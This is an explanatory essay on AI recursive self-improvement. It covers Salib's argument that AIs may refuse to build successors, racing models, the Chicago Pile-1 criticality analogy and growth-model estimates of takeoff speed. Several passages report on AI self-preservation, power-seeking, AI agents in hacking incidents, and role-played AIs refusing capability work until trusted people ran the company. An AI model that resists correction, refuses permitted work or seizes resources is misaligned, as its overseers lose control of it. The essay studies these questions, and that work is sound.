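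The worry about copies seems fairly easy to deal with. Another reader suggested that the AI could delete each copy once that copy finished its task and forbid copies from making more copies. Others asked why an AI could not change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it would refuse to go back. This is much less of a problem if the original, rather than the modified version, is in charge and tests modified copies before relying on them.

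Some software progress also leaves goals untouched. If an AI writes code that runs the same network in half the time on the same chips, it can do twice as much thinking without changing any of the numbers that encode its goals. But it can benefit from a new training method only by training a network with it. An AI that accepted Salib's argument could therefore still make itself considerably more productive, but it would avoid research that ends in a newly trained system, at least until it had solved alignment. That would matter a great deal to the argument for fast progress, because new training methods are one of the main sources of software progress.

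### When standing still is dangerous

The agent may not get the 10 units it expects from staying as it is. Salib himself points out that people are likely to stop running an old model once they have a better one. If an agent that stays as it is has a chance *q* of losing everything, staying is worth 10(1 − *q*), and the chance of a shared goal only has to exceed (1 − *q*)/10.

| What happens if the agent does not improve | Value of staying | Chance of a shared goal needed |
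|---|---|---|
| It continues safely | 10 | 10% |
| It has a 50% chance of losing everything | 5 | 5% |
| It has an 80% chance of losing everything | 2 | 2% |
| It has an 80% chance of being replaced by a system that has a 5% chance of sharing its goal | 6 | 6% |

The last row assumes that a replacement with the same goal would also achieve 100 units, so staying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 6. An AI that expects people to build a decent successor has less reason to risk building its own.

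The danger also has to be one that improvement would remove. If a rival has an 80% chance of destroying the agent whether or not it improves, both options lose four fifths of their value and the threshold returns to 10%. If the danger is replacement, some kinds of improvement bring it closer. Manheim argues that AIs doing research for a company are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model as soon as it has a better one.

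Rivalry can also push an agent to act, because it fears that the other side will act first. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, modelled two parties each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each party gains 1 by starting, and each start does expected damage *r* to both. He had companies and countries in mind, but the same reasoning applies to two AIs if a successor that got out of control would harm both.

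If the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does. When *r* is 3/4, each party does better by starting, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, a party that starts also harms itself, so both should hold back.

Two parties starting might do no more damage than one, for example if such processes either always end in disaster or never do. If *r* is again 3/2, a party that starts alone gets −1/2, so it should hold back if it expects the other to hold back. But if the other party is going to start, the damage will happen anyway, and joining in gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. So each party should do what it expects the other to do. Conitzer thinks that holding back is the more natural outcome, and that if both start, the best explanation is that everybody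 had gradually got used to pushing ahead.

Salib expects AIs to coordinate better than people do. He argues that only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, that identical copies could predict one another, and that AIs might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. The last reason is hard to reconcile with his claim that an AI can't easily align a successor because its learned goals are hidden in an unreadable network. If so, showing another AI that network would not prove much, as Salib partly concedes in a footnote. Identical copies have a better chance of coordinating, but competing companies train different models.

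Human behaviour also suggests that fear may not be enough to stop an AI from improving itself. People who understand the dangers of AI have kept building it, partly because they expect others to do so. A participant in the discussion of Manheim's post expected AIs to reason the same way, since each could tell itself that another company's AI would go ahead regardless. Another replied that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that AIs should become less unsure as they get better at thinking.

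### AIs that do not care about their successors

An agent whose goals end with its current task has no stake in what its successors want, so it would have no reason to refuse to build one. It would also have little reason to start, because it would not be around to benefit.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* goes further, arguing that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that a company starts up for short tasks, with no lasting entity that coordinates them. On this view, AI-driven AI research is a faster development process rather than self-modification, and there is no persistent self whose goals could be lost. If this is right, Salib's argument fails, but so does the claim that an AI would begin improving itself to serve its own goals, and the research would go ahead only because people wanted it to.

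An AI might also value faster progress for its own sake, whatever its successors' goals. Manheim considers this case and that of an AI that regards its successors as good enough representatives of its values. He thinks the second AI would usually be mistaken, because companies try to give each generation goals that suit the company. But training could make that mistake common because, as one participant in the discussion pointed out, AIs are under pressure to believe whatever makes them more productive at AI research, including that existing alignment methods will work on their successors.

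### Evidence from existing systems

If Salib's argument is right, AIs able to do AI research will be reluctant to do it. When Salib first posted the paper in 2023, he reported that GPT-4 readily explained the risk that a better AI would pose to an existing one. This shows only that GPT-4 could explain the argument. It was not yet very good at machine-learning research, so it had no real opportunity to act on the argument.

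By late 2026, AIs were much closer to having the opportunity to improve themselves. Conitzer asked a commercially available AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It trained a small one from that single instruction, which gave little detail about how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The AI clearly did not object to AI research as such. But the model it built was far weaker than itself and posed no threat to it, so the trial doesn't test Salib's prediction. The trial also doesn't support the view that AIs will improve themselves unprompted, since Conitzer asked for both steps.

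Thorstad's example of the agent that learned to value keys is a clearer case of a system pursuing an intermediate goal nobody gave it. Salib points out that half the keys in the agent's new environment were useless, but it collected them anyway, as a person might out of habit. Instrumental convergence predicts instead that agents will gather things because they are useful. If AIs acquire intermediate goals as this agent did, whether they pursue better cognition will depend on whether training rewarded it.

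For language models, the evidence concerns survival and unauthorised access more than self-improvement. Ngo, Mindermann and a colleague argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that AIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to pursue their goals by seeking power, and a later revision reviews direct observations published up to early 2025. Manheim says there is already empirical evidence of self-preservation in current systems. AI agents have also been involved in real hacking incidents. Conitzer considers the security risk undeniable, but notes that people disagree about how much responsibility lies with the AIs and how much with the humans who instructed them. An AI that gains access to a computer has acquired a resource, which gives some support to premise 1 but falls well short of deciding to train a more capable successor.

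Role-playing exercises have come closer to that decision, though with people playing the AIs. In one that a participant described in the discussion of Manheim's post, all the AIs had goals that differed from their developers' and declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the result. In another, the American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the company. These players reasoned as Salib expects minds of roughly human ability to reason, but trained systems may not.

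A direct test would give an AI agent a long task and enough compute to train a successor, without telling it to train one. If the agent ignored the opportunity, it might be avoiding the risk that the successor would have different goals, as Salib predicts, or it might have no tendency to improve itself. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying how likely the successor was to share the agent's goal. An agent of the kind Salib describes would start to improve itself once that chance was high enough, while an agent without that tendency would carry on with its task.

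## Criticality and the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Whether an AI or its developers start the research, the argument for fast progress depends on premise 4, that each improvement yields enough further improvement to pass a threshold. Proponents often explain this threshold by comparing AI research to a nuclear reactor, where physicists can define the threshold exactly and measure how close the reactor is to it.

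### How a chain reaction works

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Many of the new neutrons instead escape from the uranium or hit something that absorbs them. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If each fission releases 2.2 neutrons on average, k reaches 1 when about 45 of every 100 neutrons split another nucleus.

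Suppose that k is 0.5 and a neutron from outside causes one fission. That fission causes half a fission on average in the next round, a quarter in the round after that, and so on, for a total of 2. For any k below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Manhattan Project physicists called this total "multiplication", according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of wartime research at Los Alamos.

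| k | Total events from one outside push |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lets the total grow without limit.

After ten rounds, a process with k = 0.99 has produced about 9.6 events and one with k = 1.01 about 10.5, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart. After a thousand rounds, the first has almost stopped at a total of about 100 events, while the second has produced more than two million.

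### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a racquets court at the University of Chicago. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. Each layer made the pile larger, so a neutron was more likely to hit uranium before it escaped, and k rose.

The few neutrons that the uranium released on its own served as the outside push. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the neutron readings from a piece of indium foil placed near the centre. The count was 42 a minute at layer 15, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count to get a number that would reach zero when the pile went critical. The number was 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, so a straight line through the two points reaches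 zero just before layer 56. As *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts, Fermi could therefore predict the critical layer before his team built it.

During construction, the team kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside the pile. Any one strip was enough to hold k below 1. On 2 December they pulled the last one out in stages. *The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982) reports that the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off, as the formula predicts for a k below 1. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the strip pulled out another foot and said that this time the count would not level off. It climbed for 28 minutes, until he had the reaction stopped at about half a watt.

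After that last pull of the cadmium rod, the neutrons were the same and the uranium nuclei split in the same way as before, but the cadmium absorbed slightly fewer neutrons.

### Why the pile was slow

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. A process with that k needs about 1,156 rounds to double:

rounds to double = ln 2 / ln k

How long this takes depends on the generation time, the time from one round to the next. Most neutrons come out at the moment of fission and cause the next fission within a tiny fraction of a second, but some fragments of the split nuclei release a neutron later. According to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a page of reactor training material, these delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total for uranium-235, in six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds.

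So small a share still sets the pace. A worked example in *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, from the same material, assumes a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The average is

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds

and nearly all of it comes from the delayed neutrons. Rounding up to 0.1 seconds gives the pile a doubling time of just under two minutes, and using 0.08 gives about a minute and a half.

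Yudkowsky also gives two minutes. Fermi reported that with the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about every minute, and that the "relaxation time", in which it grows by a factor of 2.718, was about two minutes. The simple average slightly underestimates the pile's growth rate, because a neutron that arrives a minute late comes from a time when there were fewer fissions. Treating the six groups separately gives a doubling time of about 76 seconds and a relaxation time of about 110 seconds, which fits Fermi's figures fairly well.

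Without the delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.995 and the reaction would have died out. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. This assumes a generation time of about 0.001 seconds, which the lecture slides *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) give for prompt neutrons in a reactor that slows them down, as the graphite did in Chicago. (Yudkowsky says the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, which would require a generation time about a tenth as long.) In the minute or so that the real pile took to double once, the intensity would have doubled more than 50 times if nothing had stopped it.

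Physicists at Los Alamos produced such a reaction on purpose in January 1945. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945) describes how they dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly, so that prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction for about a hundredth of a second. In that time the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion, or about 40 doublings.

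Generation time therefore matters as much as k for the speed of any feedback process. If AI research had a k of 2 but each round took five years, its output would double every five years. With a k of 1.1 and rounds of six months, it would double in a little over three and a half years.

### From piles to minds

The mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), eight years after the Chicago experiment. He was discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He suggested that a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a pile below critical size after a neutron enters it. Most human minds seemed to him subcritical too, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive. A few are "supercritical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine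 could be made supercritical.

Turing did not claim that this passage was a convincing argument, and said it was better described as a recitation "tending to produce belief". He was also asking a different question from the one in premise 4. A mind that is supercritical in his sense has many ideas, but those ideas need not make it better at having ideas. For example, a machine could produce new theorems forever without improving its own design.

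Yudkowsky applied the comparison to self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he calls k the "return on investment" for neutrons and asks what the return is when an AI invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking. He describes three possibilities:

- **k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle":** each gain in ability takes exponentially more work, so the returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that put in 1,000 units of work would get back about 6.908 units. If it reinvested those as well, its return would rise only to 6.915, and further reinvestment would add almost nothing.
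- **k slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion":** AI joins a world economy that already grows by reinvesting what it produces, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **Prompt k far above 1, the "intelligence explosion":** an AI improves quickly by rewriting its software or getting more of the computers that already exist, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The physics term "prompt" also applies to AI progress. Suppose that software improvements alone give a k of 0.8, with each round taking three months, and that better AI also leads to new chips, which add another 0.3 but take three years to arrive. The total k is 1.1, so progress sustains itself, but it doubles only about every seven years because it depends on the chips. If software alone had a k of 1.1, progress would double in less than two years. Chicago Pile-1 resembled the first case, because it needed its delayed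 neutrons to keep k above 1.

Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy and starts with a pile only because it is a simple process. He also says that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to predict when the trace would stop levelling off, but that nobody understands ways of thinking well enough to make a similar prediction about AI.

### The newer version of the comparison

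*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question with "Probably". It uses the chain reaction for a narrower purpose, to argue that steady progress on benchmarks doesn't mean AI will stay predictable. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, but the reaction then grows instead of dying out.

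Chicago Pile-1 is a counterexample to the claim that gradual causes must have gradual effects. But we can't infer from it that AI research has such a threshold. Many processes respond smoothly throughout, as when a bath fills faster the further someone opens the tap.

The same page cites humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. They evolved in small steps, yet only humans have been to the moon. The argument is that if small steps led to a large gain in capability in humans, they can probably do so in AI.

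The human case is evidence that small changes in a brain can eventually make a very large difference to what a species achieves, but it is weaker evidence about k. Yudkowsky points out that people gained agriculture, science and computers without being able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Much of the progress from early humans to the moon landing therefore came from knowledge that people passed on and added to. That feedback process differs from a mind redesigning itself, and it took thousands of years. There is also only one such case. The website acknowledges that AI may not cross the same thresholds, because AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

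Its authors say they don't know where any thresholds lie. They add that their case for human extinction doesn't depend on thresholds, because it requires only that AI eventually surpasses people, quickly or slowly. They think thresholds matter because they could leave people little time to react. But the claim that the interval between human-level research and transformative capability may be short does depend on the threshold.

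### What k would mean in AI research

To give k a value for AI research, we first have to define an event. Suppose an event is an improvement that lets developers reach the same result with 1% less compute. A generation is then the time needed to find such an improvement, build it into the AI systems that do research, and get the next improvements from them. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement causes, not counting those that people would have found anyway.

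Suppose a company's human researchers would find 100 improvements a year without help from AI. These are like neutrons supplied to a chain reaction from outside. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more (k = 0.5), the company will end up with 200 a year, and if k is 0.9 it will end up with 1,000. So AI could make research ten times as fast while k was still below the threshold of 1, and progress would gradually die out if the people stopped working.

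The value of k also depends on the length chosen for a generation. Something that doubles every 25 years has a k of 2 if a generation is 25 years, but about 1.03 if it is one year. We therefore learn little about the world economy from Yudkowsky's remark that its k is slightly above 1 unless he specifies the length of a generation. If growth is steady, whether k is above 1 doesn't depend on this choice.

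Ideas also last longer than neutrons. A neutron is used up when it splits a nucleus, but a better algorithm keeps helping with research until something replaces it, which may take months or years. k has to include everything the algorithm leads to in that time, which makes a high k easier to reach. But the next improvement may take more work than the last, and this has no close equivalent in a pile that has barely begun to use its fuel.

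### A multiplication factor that changes

The k of Chicago Pile-1 depended on its materials, its shape and the position of its rods. It barely changed while the pile ran, apart from small variations that Fermi attributed mainly to air pressure. So once the trace had started to climb, he could expect it to keep climbing.

A stronger reaction can lower its own k. In one of the Los Alamos experiments, a burst heated the material until it blistered and the assembly expanded by about an eighth of an inch. The expansion reduced the assembly's multiplication so much that the physicists could get no more bursts from it.

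Research may do something similar as the easier ideas run out. Suppose k begins at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round. One improvement leads to 1.5 in the second round and 2.1 in the third, and the number peaks at about 3.6 in the sixth and seventh. After that k is below 1 and the process dies away, with a total of about 27 improvements. If k had stayed at 1.5, the total would have passed 250 by the twelfth round and would still be growing. Measuring k in the first round would not distinguish the two cases.

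But k could also rise. Better AI might choose experiments more wisely or open up a line of research that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI or a company that meets an obstacle will look for a way round it, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a cadmium rod back out. If chips are scarce, an AI or company can look for methods that need fewer of them. A forecaster therefore has to know both the current k for research and how it changes as improvements accumulate. Growth models usually express this change with the returns parameter, r, instead of a fixed k.

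Fermi could watch his pile approach the threshold. In principle, AI researchers could look for the same sign, because the closer k is to 1, the more follow-on improvements each human discovery should produce. But they would have to separate those improvements from the ones people would have made anyway, and they could not assume that the next advance would behave much like the last, as Fermi could with each layer of his pile.

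### The jump in explosive power

Nuclear history includes a second abrupt change, a jump in the power of explosives, which is easy to confuse with a pile going critical. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

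That jump came from the energy in a nucleus, which is on a completely different scale from chemical energy, with no source in between for engineers to try first. Critical mass does not explain it, because older explosives also use chain reactions, though chemical ones. Grace also considers whether the need for a critical mass kept people from building weak nuclear weapons earlier, which would have made progress look more gradual. She replies that nobody knew there was any reason to concentrate uranium until the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the weapons had improved steadily over those years, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

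Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this jump in AI. An equivalent would be a new source of capability thousands of times better than existing methods, with nothing usable in between. Someone could discover such a source whether k for AI research was above or below 1.

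## When feedback in AI research would accelerate

To assess premise 4, people who model AI progress compare how fast the easy ideas run out with how fast AI gets better at research. Progress accelerates if AI gets better faster than the ideas run out.

### Early statements of the problem

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence about the returns on cognitive reinvestment in the evolution of human brains, the progress of computer chips and the strength of chess programs over time, but he did not find a formula for them. He proposed that each side of the debate write down the return curves it believed in and state which curves were already inconsistent with the historical evidence.

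In an older post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used bonds to show that a feedback loop can exist and still have little effect. Suppose bonds pay 10% a year. An investor who reinvests half the interest doubles their holding about every 14 years. An investor who reinvests 0.1% of the interest also has a feedback loop, but their holding takes almost 7,000 years to double.

Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

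rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

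Bostrom's ratio is true more or less by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes a given amount of effort produce less. The ratio gives a forecast only when combined with a claim about how recalcitrance changes as AI improves.

### The standard model

Most recent models do this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both apply it to AI. It can be written as

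dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a company can get from a fixed amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **λ (lambda)** measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have to spend time coordinating it.
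- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more effort each further doubling of A requires.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software as a proportion of its present level:

growth rate = c · L^λ / A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, with effort on top and difficulty underneath. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, the amount of labour depends on the software. A company that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, so with hardware fixed, L is proportional to A. Substituting that into the equation gives

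growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. The returns parameter r is the ratio of the two, λ/β, so the threshold is at r = 1. It also has a more concrete meaning. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but that also has its threshold at 1.)

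Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The AI researchers become more numerous or faster, but not more intelligent. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because AIs could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine gains in labour and intelligence.

### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

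The last equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, that factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 512 years | No limit |
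| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.65 years | 1.71 years |

When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially. When r is 1.2, the doubling times form a series that adds up to a finite number:

1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + 0.71 + … ≈ 9.2

The whole series therefore lasts about nine times as long as the first doubling, and the equation reaches infinity at the end. Most of the growth comes very late. Software is 64 times better than at the start when half the time has passed, and a million times better when a tenth of the time is left.

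When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings continue. At r = 0.7, for example, the level of software eventually rises roughly as time to the power 2.3. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas the AI researchers keep working however slow their progress becomes.

The acceleration shown in the table would be milder if λ were lower. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 18 times as long as the first doubling. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but forecasting how sharply also requires λ or β.

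### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates r from past progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years, for example, and software efficiency doubles every year and a half, r is about 1.3. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

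Davidson and Tom Houlden continued the work in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They gave r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, and let it fall as software approached its limits. They also varied how much full automation would initially speed up research, from 2 to 32 times. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

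The initial speed-up can matter more than whether r is above 1. If r is only 0.7 but automation makes research so fast that the first doubling takes one month, software becomes 32 times better in about ten months. If r is 1.2 but the first doubling takes two years, the same gain takes eight years. AI could therefore go from human-level research to transformative capability quickly even with r below 1, provided enough doublings happen before progress slows too much.

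Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from far below the threshold to far above it, and the 60% comes largely from their judgement about the inputs. Their evidence can establish at most that an r above 1 is plausible. That evidence comes from people doing research with growing amounts of compute, but the forecast is about AIs doing research with a fixed amount.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself today if companies stopped adding researchers and compute. They call such a speed-up "self-sustaining acceleration". It is a stronger condition than a chain reaction with k just above 1, because growth that continues at a steady rate does not meet it.

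In their model the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the effects along it. A better algorithm makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study they use found that software efficiency triples each year. They assume research effort also triples, because staff and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. The first factor is therefore 1.

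They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. They estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training compute, grows by a factor of 2.718. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if each extra point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

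Nobody has measured that effect directly, but a rough upper estimate is possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Evidence from around then did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If that is right, and the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

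With 9%, the formula gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect per point to be increasing, so the most recent point could have added considerably more than the first.

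The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He wrote in September 2026 that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but he thinks diminishing returns at every step will prevent a runaway process unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

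A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger has a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2. The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use would give that strength if the same 16 points had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That range is not far from the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a survey they cite. So two estimates of the loop's strength can differ greatly because of a fairly ordinary disagreement about how much AI helps researchers.

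### Why the estimates differ

The two results are compatible because Forethought's r describes research after AI has taken over all of it, while Cunningham and colleagues' 9% describes a period in which people still did much of the work. If AI did all the research and each doubling of software efficiency doubled research effort, the last two factors in the formula would multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set that return at 1, which is on the threshold and not far below Forethought's middle value of 1.2.

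Their value of 1 is very uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast software improves. Some count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Others also count everything developers do afterwards to make the model more useful. The table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect and assumes in every row that research effort triples each year.

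| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (the value they use) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole process, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort is no easier to measure. If software efficiency tripled each year, r would be about 1.6 if effort doubled and below 1 if effort more than tripled. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort has recently been growing much faster than the number of staff. Companies mostly don't publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, though doing so could resolve much of this uncertainty.

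Adding AI researchers may also speed up progress less than adding human ones does. An estimate of r based on human history already includes the λ of human research teams. If copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas, their λ will be lower, and r will fall in proportion. With β unchanged, halving λ would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.6. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. It says the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, but calls for more experimental data. The experiments used existing agents, and better ones might divide up the work more effectively.

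Some arguments against an intelligence explosion rely on β alone. In the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since Forethought also assumes that ideas get harder to find. An explosion depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than they get harder to find.

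Some of the measured software progress may also depend on growing compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time, might multiply the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. A historian of AI would record a fourfold gain in software, but a company that had kept to small runs would have gained only 10%. A forecast for fixed hardware therefore shouldn't count the full fourfold gain.

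Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and that their training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

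Even a correct estimate of r might not hold for long. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half, because the cost of the other is unchanged. Other procedures are close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts.

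The estimates may also be going out of date. Most of them appeared before November 2026, when the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard model, software reaches infinity in a finite time if r is above 1, which Ord calls "singular growth". He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would presumably stop it first. But the equation could still describe a large part of the process, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

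Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to be singular. The standard model makes the rate of improvement proportional to a power of A, mainly because powers are convenient. If the rate is instead some general function f(A) that stays positive, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the time for every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

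Growth is singular only if this total is finite. It is finite for A^1.001 but infinite for A itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Between them is a narrow class of functions such as

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If A starts at 2 and the logarithm is natural, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The doublings keep getting shorter, roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but their total time grows without limit. A therefore grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

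Ord thinks such an equation could describe real research. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each gets a small boost from the others' work that grows with the logarithm of A. Total progress is then proportional to A · log A. But if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could easily fall out of this class. Ord says he would consider it little more than an interesting footnote if research were really continuous.

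### Why the generation time has to shrink

The continuous equations leave out the generation time, the length of one round of research, which Ord argues that modellers have neglected.

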